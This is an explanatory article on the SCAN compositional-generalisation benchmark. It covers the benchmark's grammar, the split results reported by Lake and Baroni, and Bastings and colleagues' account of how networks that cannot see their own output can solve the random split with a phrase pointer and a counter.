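# How a standard neural network can score perfectly on the SCAN benchmark without compositional generalisation

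## The SCAN commands and what they were meant to test

SCAN is a dataset of 20,910 short commands in simplified English, each paired with the sequence of actions that carries it out. For example, "jump twice" is paired with JUMP JUMP. Lake and Baroni introduced it in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018) to test whether neural networks that have learned some of the commands can produce the right actions for new ones made from the same words. The name stands for a simplified version of the CommAI Navigation tasks, an older set of exercises for artificial agents.

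SCAN was meant to test compositional generalisation, which means handling a new combination correctly by knowing its parts and the rules that combine them. A network can score 100% on one of SCAN's tests without this ability. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) reports that score for a simplified network that had no access to its own previous outputs, and proposes a reversed dataset, NACS, on which such networks do much worse. The perfect score comes from SCAN's easiest test, which assigns commands to training at random. The same networks get most commands wrong when the test requires longer action sequences than any in training, and nearly all of them wrong when "jump" appears in training only on its own.

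### A verb nobody has heard before

Lake and Baroni explain compositional generalisation with a made-up verb, "dax". Someone who learns what "dax" means will understand "dax twice" and "sing and dax" without an example of either, because they already know how "twice" modifies a verb and how "and" joins two verbs. A learner without this ability would have to learn "dax twice", "dax thrice" and "walk and dax" separately, and a language has far too many combinations to learn one at a time.

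Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They argued that this is because thoughts have reusable parts, and that a neural network, which has no such parts built in, is therefore the wrong model of the mind. Researchers have disputed the argument ever since, and Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) that no neural network has yet met the challenge.

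Lake and Baroni wanted to find out by experiment what modern networks can do, and a small invented language has an advantage over English for this purpose. A network trained on ordinary text may fail because the text lacked the evidence it needed, or succeed by relying on memorised fragments. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) makes both points in favour of artificial data. Lake and Baroni wrote every rule in SCAN, so they know exactly which commands a learner who had the rules could carry out.

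### The grammar and its 20,910 commands

SCAN has thirteen words and six actions. The verbs "walk", "look", "run" and "jump" each name one action. "Turn left" and "turn right" name the other two, LTURN and RTURN. The remaining words modify or join the words or phrases next to them.

The smallest complete expressions are the basic forms, and there are 34 of them:

- the four verbs alone, which makes 4;
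- a verb with a direction, such as "jump left", which makes 8, plus "turn left" and "turn right", for 10 directed forms;
- each of those 10 with "opposite" in the middle ("jump opposite left") and again with "around" ("jump around left"), which makes 20.

Each of the 34 basic forms can stand alone or be followed by "twice" or "thrice", which gives 34 × 3 = 102 phrases. A command is either one phrase or two phrases joined by "and" or "after", so there are 102 + 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,910 commands. The grammar has no recursion, so it can't produce "jump twice thrice" or join three phrases, and the longest commands have nine words.

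The rules that turn a command into actions are just as compact. In the table, *u* stands for any of the four verbs, and *x* and *y* stand for longer pieces of a command, such as phrases. The rules for "right" are the same as for "left", with RTURN in place of LTURN.

| Words | Actions |
|---|---|
| walk, look, run, jump | WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP |
| turn left | LTURN |
| *u* left | LTURN *u* |
| turn opposite left | LTURN LTURN |
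| *u* opposite left | LTURN LTURN *u* |
| turn around left | LTURN LTURN LTURN LTURN |
| *u* around left | LTURN *u* LTURN *u* LTURN *u* LTURN *u* |
| *x* twice | *x* *x* |
| *x* thrice | *x* *x* *x* |
| *x* and *y* | *x* *y* |
| *x* after *y* | *y* *x* |

By these rules, "jump thrice and turn left twice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP LTURN LTURN, and "look around right" becomes RTURN LOOK RTURN LOOK RTURN LOOK RTURN LOOK. A command with "after" also reverses the order of its two phrases. In "jump opposite left after walk twice", the first phrase gives LTURN LTURN JUMP and the second gives WALK WALK, so the correct output is WALK WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP.

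Each command has exactly one correct output. The measure throughout is exact-match accuracy, the share of test items whose entire action sequence is correct, so one wrong action in a sequence of thirty counts as a failure.

### The networks

Lake and Baroni treated the task as a kind of translation and used sequence-to-sequence networks, which read one string of tokens and write another, token by token. Their networks were recurrent, meaning that they handle a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, called the state, from each step to the next.

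The part that reads is the encoder. At word number *t* it computes a new state from its last state and the current word:

hₜ = E(hₜ₋₁, wₜ)

Here E is a function that the network learns in training and wₜ is a list of numbers that represents the word. After the last word, the encoder's state has to summarise the whole command. It becomes the starting state of the decoder, the part that writes. The decoder then produces actions one by one, and at each step *i* it computes

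gᵢ = D(gᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁)

where gᵢ is the decoder's state and aᵢ₋₁ is the action it wrote just before. From gᵢ it calculates a probability for each possible next action, with a stop marker among the options. For "jump twice" the decoder starts from a start marker and writes JUMP; that JUMP goes back in as input, and the decoder writes a second JUMP; the second JUMP goes back in, and the decoder stops.

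Feeding the last output back in makes sense in translation, where the next French word depends on the French words already written. It is less obviously useful in SCAN. This connection is separate from the decoder's state, so one can remove it and keep the state, as Bastings and colleagues later did.

Squeezing a whole sentence into a single list of numbers is hard on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this held translation networks back, and they gave the decoder a way around it. Their mechanism, attention, keeps the encoder's state for every word and lets the decoder draw on all of them at every step. For each input word *t* the network computes a score eᵢₜ from the decoder's previous state and the encoder's state at that word. It then turns the scores into weights that are positive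 and add up to 1:

αᵢₜ = exp(eᵢₜ) / Σⱼ exp(eᵢⱼ)

The weighted sum of the encoder's states, cᵢ = αᵢ₁h₁ + αᵢ₂h₂ + … + αᵢₙhₙ, is the context vector. It joins the other two inputs of the decoder:

gᵢ = D(gᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

When a decoder with attention writes the actions for "jump opposite left after walk twice", it can put most of its attention weight on "walk" and "twice" for the first two actions and then shift it to "jump opposite left". The network has to learn this alignment from training data that contain only commands and correct action sequences, without labels showing which word goes with which action.

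Lake and Baroni tried three recurrent designs: simple recurrent networks, plus LSTMs and GRUs, which have gates that control what the state keeps and drops. They ran each design with and without attention and varied the number of layers, their size and the amount of dropout (randomly switching off units during training to guard against memorisation), for a total of 180 architectures. They trained each architecture five times on every test, with 100,000 command presentations per run. During training, the decoder received its own previous output half of the time and the correct previous action the other half.

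### Three ways to divide the commands

Each SCAN test is a split, a way of dividing the commands into a training set and a test set. All splits use the same rules, but they vary in how much the test commands differ from the training commands.

The random split puts a randomly chosen 80% of the commands in training and the other 20% in the test. The length split trains on every command that needs up to 22 actions and tests on those that need 24 to 48 (no command needs exactly 23). The held-out-word split is the closest to the "dax" example. One command appears in training only on its own, while the other verbs and modifiers appear in all their combinations. The test consists of the combinations that contain the held-out command. Lake and Baroni made one version for "jump" and another for "turn left". Researchers still use this split. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*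 (2026), for example, holds out "jump" in much the same way.

Hupkes and colleagues distinguish two abilities that match these harder splits fairly well. Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts in new ways, such as understanding "jump twice" after seeing "jump" and "run twice" in training. Productivity is the ability to handle sequences longer than any seen in training.

The table shows the size of each split, as listed on TensorFlow's *scan* page, and the accuracy that Lake and Baroni reported. The "best score" is the highest five-run average that any of the 180 architectures reached on that split, so each figure comes from a different network. The last column shows how the best overall architecture, an LSTM with two layers of 200 units and no attention, scored on every split.

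| Split | Training items | Test items | Best score | Best network overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16,728 | 4,182 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Length | 16,990 | 3,920 | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| "Turn left" held out | 21,890 | 1,208 | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| "Jump" held out | 14,670 | 7,706 | 1.2% | 0.08% |

The test sizes in the bottom two rows follow from the grammar. "Jump" occurs in 7 of the 34 basic forms and so in 21 of the 102 phrases, which puts it in 7,707 commands, or 7,706 without "jump" on its own. "Turn left" as a unit occurs in only three phrases (alone, with "twice" and with "thrice"), while "turn around left" and "turn opposite left" stay in training, so its test is much smaller. The training sets look too large because they include many copies of "jump" or "turn left" on its own. Lake and Baroni repeated that command until it made up about a tenth of all training presentations, to make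 sure the network learned it well.

### Success on the random split

Accuracy of 99.8% on the random split left little room for improvement. Simple recurrent networks were the exception. The best of them scored below 1.5% without attention, and they averaged 59.7% with it. Attention made no essential difference for LSTMs and GRUs, which Lake and Baroni attributed to the commands being short.

Lake and Baroni then cut the training data to see how much the network needed. With 1% of the commands, about 210 examples, their best overall network got about 5% of the test right. With 2% it got about 54%, and with 4% about 93%. They were cautious about taking this as evidence that the network had learned the rules from a few cases. They pointed out that even in the 2% condition, every phrase in the test set also occurred in training, on average eight times. The repetition is far heavier in the full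 random split. For example, each half of the test command "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" occurs 83 times in the training set, combined with other phrases. The network only has to combine two familiar phrases in a new pairing, which Lake and Baroni called a "mix-and-match" strategy.

### Failure on longer sequences

On the length split, the best network, a small GRU with attention, got 20.8%. The best overall network got 13.8%. Nearly all of its successes were among the shortest sequences in the test, and its accuracy dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions. It also succeeded only with commands of eight or nine words. In training, all sequences of 20 or more actions had come from commands of those lengths, so the network did well only where the test most resembled its training data.

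To test whether the decoder was stopping too early, Lake and Baroni forced it to continue to the correct length. Accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2% for the small GRU and from 13.8% to 23.6% for the best overall network, so early stopping explains a good part of the GRU's failure but rather little of the other network's.

The length split also tests unfamiliar phrases, not only length. A phrase such as "jump around left thrice" needs 24 actions by itself, so no phrase of that kind can occur in training. By the rules of the grammar, 3,144 of the 3,920 test commands contain one. A learner that knows the rules would have no trouble with these commands, since "around" and "thrice" both occur in training in other combinations, but a learner that must have seen each phrase before would fail on about four fifths of the test.

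### "Turn left" and "jump"

The network scored 90.3% on the held-out "turn left" commands and 1.2% on the held-out "jump" commands, although the two tests would look alike to a person. Lake and Baroni attribute the gap to how the output actions appear in training. Many training commands, such as "walk left" and "jump around left", produce the action LTURN, so the network gets many examples of where it belongs. JUMP, however, occurs in training only as the answer to "jump".

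Even the good result included odd errors. In a typical run of the best overall network, all 45 errors in the "turn left" test were on commands that joined another phrase to plain "turn left" or to "turn left thrice". The network carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but got "jump right and turn left" wrong. A person who knows what the words mean would be very unlikely to make that mistake.

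With "jump", the same architecture solved two combined commands in a typical run, and both begin with a plain jump ("jump and run opposite right" is one). To find out why it failed on the rest, Lake and Baroni compared the encoder's final states for different commands by cosine similarity, which reaches 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The state for "run" was close to those for "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), but the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network therefore did not represent "jump" like the other verbs, and what it had learned about "run twice" did not carry over to "jump".

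The test may be unfair, since seeing "jump" only as a single command in isolation gives a network little reason to treat jumping like walking. Lake and Baroni therefore ran another experiment, adding a few combined "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining commands was 38.3% with eight different additions, 77.8% with sixteen and 88.4% with thirty-two. The network thus learns to use "jump" gradually as it sees more examples, whereas a learner with a rule for "twice" would need no examples of jumping twice. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports that small transformers, a design built around attention that came after the recurrent networks used in 2018, also fail, scoring zero on the "jump" split when trained from scratch with no special help.

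In 2018 Lake and Baroni only suspected that people would find such a test easy. *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (Lake, Linzen and Baroni, 2019) tested this with thirty volunteers. Nonsense words replaced the English words and coloured circles replaced the actions, so that nobody could rely on knowing what "twice" means. Four of the words stood for single colours and three were functions, one of which repeated a colour three times. One colour word appeared only by itself in the study examples and then in every test item, just as "jump" does. The participants correctly answered 84.3% of the items with one function and 76.0% of those that combined several. Recurrent networks trained on the same 14 examples never exceeded 2.5%.

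The comparison is somewhat tilted in people's favour. The figures exclude participants who failed attention checks or did not finish the study phase in time, and including them lowers the 84.3% to 72.0%. The examples also stayed on the screen during the test, and the participants had a lifetime of experience with language, while the networks started with none. Still, the gap is so wide that it's hard to call the "jump" test unreasonable.

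### What Lake and Baroni concluded

Lake and Baroni also tried a small version of the experiment outside SCAN. They trained a network on short English and French sentence pairs and added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy", with the translation "je suis daxiste". The network correctly translated one of eight new sentences containing "daxy". It correctly translated all eight with "tired", an adjective that had appeared in 80 different constructions in training.

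Their negative verdict rests on the length split and on "jump". In both cases, they argue, the training data contain enough evidence to learn the rules, since every modifier and connective appears in many combinations. A learner that had the rule of translating "x twice" by repeating the translation of x could translate "jump twice" once it knew what "jump" meant. They concluded that the networks could not extract such rules. They counted the networks' success on the random split and on "turn left" as an important positive result, and left it to later research to find out what the networks were doing when they succeeded.

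## The shortcut: translating with a pointer and a counter

Bastings and colleagues examined the data to explain why the networks succeeded on the random split, and found that a very simple procedure would be enough. It translates a command one phrase at a time, using a pointer to mark the current phrase and a counter to track how much of that phrase it has translated. It never has to look back at the actions it has already written.

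Three features of the grammar make this possible. The actions of one phrase don't depend on the other phrase, and even the longest phrases, such as "jump around left thrice", produce only 24 actions. The two phrases swap places at most once per command, when "after" joins them. "Twice" and "thrice" only repeat actions, which a counter can handle. This all depends on the grammar having no recursion. If a command could chain any number of phrases with "after", the procedure would need a list of remaining phrases that could grow without limit. If "twice" could be applied repeatedly to the same phrase, the count would have no upper limit.

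Recurrent networks can learn to count, and Bastings and colleagues cite two papers on this. Rodriguez and Wiles found that simple recurrent networks can develop a counting strategy for a small palindrome language. Weiss and colleagues showed that LSTMs can learn to count without limit, while GRUs can't. This limit on GRUs hardly matters in SCAN, since no command needs more than 48 actions.

### The procedure step by step

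Bastings and colleagues describe the procedure only in outline, but the details follow from the grammar. Every phrase translates into a short unit of actions, repeated until the output reaches a certain length. In the table, *u* again stands for any verb, and "right" works like "left".

| Phrase | Repeating unit | Number of actions |
|---|---|---|
| *u* | *u* | 1 |
| *u* left | LTURN *u* | 2 |
| *u* opposite left | LTURN LTURN *u* | 3 |
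| *u* around left | LTURN *u* | 8 |
| turn left | LTURN | 1 |
| turn opposite left | LTURN | 2 |
| turn around left | LTURN | 4 |

"Twice" doubles the number of actions and "thrice" triples it, while the repeating unit stays the same. The whole procedure then has three steps:

1. Put the pointer on the second phrase if the command contains "after", and otherwise on the first. Set the counter to 1.
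2. Write the action that the repeating unit gives for the current count, then add 1 to the counter.
3. When the phrase has reached its full length, move the pointer to the other phrase and set the counter back to 1. If no phrase is left, stop.

The command "jump around left twice after walk" contains "after", so the pointer goes first to "walk", which produces one action. It then moves to "jump around left twice", where "around" produces LTURN JUMP four times and "twice" produces the same eight actions again.

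| Step | Phrase under the pointer | Count | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | walk | 1 of 1 | WALK |
| 2 | jump around left twice | 1 of 16 | LTURN |
| 3 | jump around left twice | 2 of 16 | JUMP |
| 4 | jump around left twice | 3 of 16 | LTURN |
| 5 | jump around left twice | 4 of 16 | JUMP |
| 6 to 17 | jump around left twice | 5 to 16 of 16 | LTURN JUMP, six more times |
| 18 | none left | | stop marker |

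The command and the step number alone determine each of the 17 actions in the result. For example, someone could work out the tenth action without the first nine. The first action is WALK, so the tenth is the ninth action of the longer phrase, and the odd-numbered actions of that phrase are all LTURN.

The procedure would need to count even with access to the previous action. In this command, LTURN follows JUMP seven times, but after the eighth JUMP the correct output is the stop marker. The procedure therefore needs some memory, which a recurrent decoder has in the state it carries from step to step. A severed network, whose decoder no longer receives its previous output token, keeps that state and can still count.

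### Why earlier outputs add no information

In many tasks, the right next token does depend on the tokens already written, even when the whole input is known. This is called a target-side dependency. Suppose an input has two correct answers, "New York" and "Mexico City". If the first word is "New", the second has to be "York", but the input alone does not determine which second word is right. *ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) uses these two names to show how a model that picks each word separately can produce "New City".

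In symbols, let X be the input and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ the output tokens, including the stop marker. An ordinary decoder assigns the output a probability of

p(Y | X) = p(y₁ | X) · p(y₂ | X, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | X, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

so each token can depend on all the earlier ones. A severed decoder can only do this:

p(Y | X) = p(y₁ | X, 1) · p(y₂ | X, 2) · … · p(yₙ | X, n)

Each factor now depends only on the input X and the step number i, not on the earlier tokens. This follows from the decoder's equations. The decoder's first state depends only on the encoder's states, which depend only on X. Each later state depends on the previous state and the context vector, which adds only information from the encoder's states, so the decoder never uses the tokens it has already written.

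Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Learning of Non-Autoregressive Transformers*, worked out how much this costs. They studied translation networks that predict all output words at once to save time, and these networks have the same limitation. However well one trains such a network, the gap between its probabilities and the true ones (measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence) can never fall below

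C = H(y₁ | X) + H(y₂ | X) + … + H(yₙ | X) − H(Y | X)

Here H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits that remains once X is known. The quantity C, the conditional total correlation, measures how strongly the output tokens depend on one another once the input is known. If "New York" and "Mexico City" are equally likely, each word has one bit of uncertainty on its own, and so does the whole answer. C is then 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, and a network that chooses the two words independently produces "New City" or "Mexico York" half of the time.

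Each SCAN command has exactly one correct output, so the command determines every action. Every H is therefore zero, C is zero, and predicting each action separately with p(yᵢ | X, i) loses no information. Kang and colleagues make the same point about copying a list or replacing the item at a given position. They contrast these tasks with randomly shuffling a list of n items, where C = n log₂ n − log₂ n! bits. For five items, C is about 4.7 bits, and a model that fills all five places independently produces a proper shuffle only 3.8% of the time. A model that conditions on the items it has already used can do the task easily.

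Real translation also has strong target-side dependencies. Huang and colleagues estimated C at 2.50 bits for a standard English–German dataset. On the BLEU scale, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, their network that predicted all words at once scored 11.79, while one that saw its earlier words scored 27.11. On an artificial dataset with a C of 0.92, the two scored almost the same, at 26.61 and 26.96. These networks were transformers without a recurrent state, so the size of the gap may not carry over to severed recurrent networks, but the comparison shows a kind of difficulty that SCAN leaves out. The same problem arises in diffusion language models, which gain speed by writing several tokens per step, and *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues, 2026) estimates C for these models.

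If C is zero, an ideal severed network could score perfectly, but the task may still be hard to learn. C is also zero on the length and "jump" splits, and the networks fail both.

### Two predictions

From this analysis, Bastings and colleagues predicted that attention would help on every version of SCAN, although Lake and Baroni had seen no such benefit for LSTMs and GRUs. They reasoned that if solving SCAN mostly means finding the right phrase and translating it, a network needs a way to line up its output with the input, and attention provides one.

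Bastings and colleagues also expected weaker decoders with attention to generalise better to new combinations of actions. A decoder that is good at tracking its own output may learn accidental patterns in the training data. In the "jump" split, for example, JUMP occurs in training only as the complete answer to "jump", so the stop marker always follows it. A decoder that receives its previous output can learn to stop after JUMP, which is right for every training command but wrong for every test command in which another action should follow. A severed decoder can't learn the pattern in this form, because it never receives the JUMP it has just produced. To test their analysis, they trained severed networks alongside ordinary ones.

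### Whether the procedure counts as composition

Bastings and colleagues conclude that their simple networks do not use composition "in any interesting way", but they don't define "interesting". One can object that applying the right local rule to each part of a command and then putting the results in the right order is exactly what composition requires.

Valvoda, Saphra and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Compositionality with Formal Languages*, supply a formal version of that objection. They start from the logician Richard Montague, who in 1970 defined a mapping from expressions to meanings as compositional if it is a homomorphism, which means that it preserves structure. For strings of symbols, the simplest version of this condition is

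f(xy) = f(x) f(y)

The translation of two joined strings must be the translation of the first followed by the translation of the second. SCAN does not meet this condition for individual words. "Twice" adds a JUMP after "jump" and a WALK after "walk", so it has no fixed translation.

Valvoda and colleagues study subsequential finite-state transducers, which can handle such cases. A transducer of this kind reads its input once, from left to right, and writes output as it goes. It has a finite number of states, and its current state and the next input symbol determine what it writes, which may be nothing, and which state it moves to. A machine with one state translates each symbol the same way every time and satisfies the equation above, but a machine with several states generally doesn't. Valvoda and colleagues give the example of a two-state machine that translates "a" and "b" each as "a",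 but "ab" as "ab", where the equation would require "aa".

Valvoda and colleagues fix this by building the state into the translation. Each symbol gets a grid that lists, for every state the machine can be in, the state it moves to and the string it writes. Combining the grids of two symbols in order gives the grid for the pair, so the grid for a long string depends only on its parts and their order. They prove that every complete machine of this type is a homomorphism in this sense. A transducer can compute all of SCAN, so a device that carries out SCAN commands by such rules is compositional by a version of Montague's definition, whether or not it reads its earlier outputs.

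This reply relies on a condition that is too easy to meet. Hupkes and colleagues point out that the principle of compositionality is formally empty unless one also restricts what counts as a part and how parts may combine. Without these limits, someone could treat every sentence as a single part with its own meaning and still satisfy the principle. Transducers raise the same problem. Valvoda and colleagues note that any finite set of input–output pairs is finite-state by definition, so a machine that simply stored all 20,910 SCAN commands would also meet the condition.

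Hupkes and colleagues suggest that it is better to ask which parts and rules a model uses and whether they match those of the language, because any model that gets new items right must have learned some parts and some way to recombine them. If the pointer-and-counter procedure works with single words and the repeating units in the table above, it is fully compositional. It would even solve the "jump" split, because it would only have to substitute JUMP for *u*. If its parts are whole phrases that the network learned one by one, a table of 102 phrases would be enough for the random split, but what the network knows about "walk" and "run" would not help it with a new verb.

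The networks fail on "jump", so they have not learned the full procedure. The verdict of Bastings and colleagues is therefore reasonable as a judgement about the networks, even though the formal objection is correct about the procedure. Valvoda and colleagues also write that Bastings and colleagues showed that a standard network could fully master SCAN, but this is true only of the random split.

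### Too many states to learn one by one

The transducer for SCAN is useful as evidence against plain memorisation. A machine that has read "jump around left twice" can't output anything yet, because "after" might come next, in which case the actions of the second phrase must come first. It must store the first phrase while it reads the second, and its state is its only memory, so it needs separate sets of states for different first phrases. Valvoda and colleagues calculate that the full machine has 7,728 states.

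They had already measured how large a transducer a network can learn. They generated 2,800 random transducers, most with between 10 and 100 states, and drew 20,000 input–output pairs from each (40,000 for some of the middle-sized ones). For each transducer, they trained an LSTM with attention on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The networks tended either to learn a transducer completely or to fail outright. The best predictor of success was how often the training data covered each transition (a combination of a state and an input symbol). Networks needed about 400 examples per transition, and the vast majority of those with fewer did not generalise.

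SCAN's random split has 16,728 training commands of at most nine words each, which adds up to at most about 150,000 transitions. A machine with 7,728 states needs at least 7,727 different transitions to reach them all, so each one gets fewer than twenty examples on average, far below 400. By the rule of 400, networks should fail, but Valvoda and colleagues found that SCAN was almost perfectly learnable on a random split.

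A network that had to learn every transition separately could not have done this. It must treat many transitions as cases of the same thing, so that what it learns about "jump around left twice" in one command also helps when that phrase appears with a different phrase. A pointer that handles one phrase at a time does this. A stored list of whole commands would do far worse, because no test command occurs in training.

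Valvoda and colleagues offer a related explanation. SCAN comes from a small synchronous context-free grammar, which builds a command and its actions side by side. They suspect that the size of such a grammar predicts learnability better than the number of transitions does, but they leave this for future work. Their threshold also isn't fixed, since larger networks needed fewer examples per transition. Still, SCAN falls short of it by a factor of about twenty, which is too much for a slightly different network to explain. The result rules out rote learning of commands, but it doesn't show whether the network learned rules about words or a list of familiar phrases, because both are far more compact than the transducer.

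### Looking inside the networks

Bastings and colleagues inferred the pointer strategy from the structure of the data and from test scores. They report no analysis of their networks' attention weights or internal states, so in 2018 the pointer was a plausible account of what a network could do, but nobody had directly confirmed that any network did it. Later researchers examined the internals of similar networks, though none studied the severed ones.

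In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019), Soulos, McCoy and colleagues trained a GRU without attention on the random split, where it scored 98.47%. Such a network has to encode the whole command as one list of numbers. To find out how that list was organised, they trained a second network to approximate it as a sum of terms, one per word, each combining a representation of the word with a representation of its role in the command. When they gave the original decoder this approximation in place of the real encoding, it still produced the correct actions for 94.83% of commands. Accuracy was 6.68% with roles based on counting words from the left, and 44.00% with the best hand-designed scheme.

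The learned roles follow the phrase structure of SCAN. One role occurs only with the word "and". Another occurs only in commands with "after", and two more mark the last words of the phrases on either side of "after". Most of the others mark a word's position within its phrase. Together, the roles indicate which phrase comes first and what each one contains, which is the information a phrase-by-phrase translator needs.

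Soulos and colleagues also tested whether the decoder uses these parts. They took the encoding of a command such as "jump opposite left", subtracted the term for "opposite" and added the term for "around". The decoder produced the correct output for the new command with high accuracy, even after several swaps in a row. A network that had memorised whole commands would not be expected to do this. The experiment also makes it harder to say that such networks have no composition at all, because the interchangeable parts are single words. However, all of these words had appeared in many combinations in training, so the result is little evidence of how a network would handle a verb it had seen only on its own.

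The network that Soulos and colleagues studied had no attention, so nothing in it could serve as a literal pointer. In *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*, Aitken, Cao and colleagues (2021) studied two designs with attention, one recurrent and one not, on a modified version of SCAN. They split each encoder and decoder state into three parts: the average for that position, the average effect of the word at that position, and a remainder. The score used to direct attention is a product of a decoder state and an encoder state, so it has nine terms, and they measured the size of each.

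The term that depends only on the two positions accounted for more than 77% of the score, so attention moved along the input largely by step number, like an advancing pointer. The networks also adjusted for words that break the one-to-one match. "And" produces no action, so the average alignment ran slightly ahead in the input to compensate. The recurrent network gave "twice" nearly the same internal state as the verb before it, so it processed "run twice" much like "run run". In the other network, which had no memory of earlier words, "twice" pushed attention back to the preceding verb.

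Two further terms brought the share above 87%. They add information about the input word, but the only information they contain from the decoder's side is the position. So although the decoders in this experiment received their previous outputs, those outputs had little effect on where attention went, which fits the formula p(yᵢ | X, i) well. This pattern is specific to the task. When Aitken and colleagues trained the same kind of network to sort letters alphabetically, the purely positional term became negligible, and attention depended on the letters themselves.

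This is the closest thing to a direct observation of the pointer, but the modified dataset was much simpler than SCAN. Its commands used only "run", "walk", "jump", "and", "left" and "twice". The researchers left out combinations of rules such as "jump left twice", and deliberately excluded word combinations that would make attention depart far from a steady left-to-right path. Because "after" and "around" are missing, the experiment doesn't show how a network jumps to the second phrase or counts through 16 actions of a single phrase. The networks got at least 98% of individual words right, which is a less strict measure than SCAN's exact-match accuracy.

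Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, find signs that networks carry out SCAN's rules only approximately. They trained small transformers on between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands, averaged each model's internal states for every word, and measured the angles between these averages. A model was more likely to get a command wrong when the averages for its words pointed in similar directions than when they were close to perpendicular. The angles predicted errors better than chance in every model tested. Lu and colleagues explain this as interference, where two words with similar representations become hard to separate when they occur together. An exact pointer-and-counter procedure would not have this weakness, because it treats "jump" and "run" alike wherever they appear.

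## The 2018 experiment with networks that cannot see their own output

To test their account of SCAN, Bastings and colleagues removed every connection that feeds the decoder its previous output token, then trained the network on the same commands. If a pointer and a counter are enough for the random split, this network should still solve it. They could then use the harder splits to test their prediction that a weaker decoder also generalises better.

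### The two connections they cut

In the ordinary decoder, the previous action comes in at two places. With the symbols from the earlier equations, each step looks like this:

gᵢ = D(gᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

oᵢ = Z(U aᵢ₋₁ + V cᵢ + W gᵢ)

The first line is the same state update as before. In the second line, U, V, W and Z are grids of learned weights, and oᵢ holds one score for each possible next action, which the network converts into probabilities. The severed decoder does without aᵢ₋₁ in both lines:

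gᵢ = D(gᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

oᵢ = Z(V cᵢ + W gᵢ)

Both connections must be removed. If the second one stayed, the network could still detect that it had just written JUMP and raise the score of the stop marker. The recurrent state and the attention mechanism remain unchanged. A side effect of removing the connections is that a wrong action has no influence on the rest of the sequence. In an ordinary decoder, it would become an input to the next step.

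### Training

The experiment tested simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs, each without attention, with attention, and with attention but severed. All the networks had 256 hidden units and a dropout rate of 0.2, and each score is an average over three training runs. This search was much narrower than that of the original SCAN experiments, which tried 180 architectures, so a low score may partly reflect settings that didn't suit the network.

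Bastings and colleagues did change one thing about the training itself, which was when it stopped. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Still Not Systematic After All These Years*, the first version of their SCAN paper, trained every network for 100,000 presentations and then tested it, even if it had performed better earlier. Bastings and colleagues set aside 10% of the training commands as a validation set and used accuracy on those commands to decide when to stop.

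The validation commands are of the same kind as the training commands, so in the "jump" split none of them combines "jump" with anything else. Early stopping selects the point in training when the network is best at familiar kinds of command, and two runs that score equally well on validation may handle "jump twice" quite differently.

### Scores on the four tests

The table gives exact-match accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over the three runs after the ± sign. The LSTM results come from the paper's supplement, because the main text covers only the other two designs.

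| Network | Random | "Turn left" held out | Length | "Jump" held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, no attention | 75.6 ± 5.4 | 26.7 ± 12.8 | 0.2 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Simple, attention | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 81.1 ± 14.7 | 9.6 ± 0.9 | 1.9 ± 1.2 |
| Simple, severed | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 92.0 ± 5.8 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | 2.7 ± 1.7 |
| GRU, no attention | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 53.4 ± 11.7 | 14.4 ± 0.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| GRU, attention | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 59.1 ± 16.8 | 18.1 ± 1.1 | 12.5 ± 6.6 |
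| GRU, severed | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 90.8 ± 3.6 | 17.8 ± 1.7 | 0.7 ± 0.4 |
| LSTM, no attention | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 56.5 ± 0.8 | 10.1 ± 2.0 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |
| LSTM, attention | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 83.8 ± 16.8 | 15.6 ± 1.6 | 9.7 ± 2.9 |
| LSTM, severed | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 57.6 ± 3.8 | 12.5 ± 1.3 | 0.8 ± 0.5 |

All three severed networks scored 100.0% on the random split, a rounded figure that allows each at most two errors on the 4,182 test commands. A severed network can track its progress only through its state, so to translate "jump around left thrice" it must keep its place through 24 steps without seeing any of the actions it has written. Even the simple recurrent network, which has no gates to protect what it stores, learned to do this.

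So the random split doesn't require access to earlier outputs. Ordinary networks may still use them, since they need not find the same solution as the networks that couldn't see their own output.

On the length split, no severed network scored above 17.8%, and the ordinary ones did about as badly. These scores are close to a limit that follows from the grammar. Only 776 of the 3,920 test commands consist entirely of phrases that occur in training, so a network that could combine any two familiar phrases but could not build a new one would score at most 19.8%. Bastings and colleagues don't say which commands their networks got right, but Lake and Baroni's analysis is consistent with networks being limited in this way. The few long commands that Lake and Baroni's networks got right almost all had 24 or 25 actions and eight or nine words, and every such test command pairs two familiar phrases.

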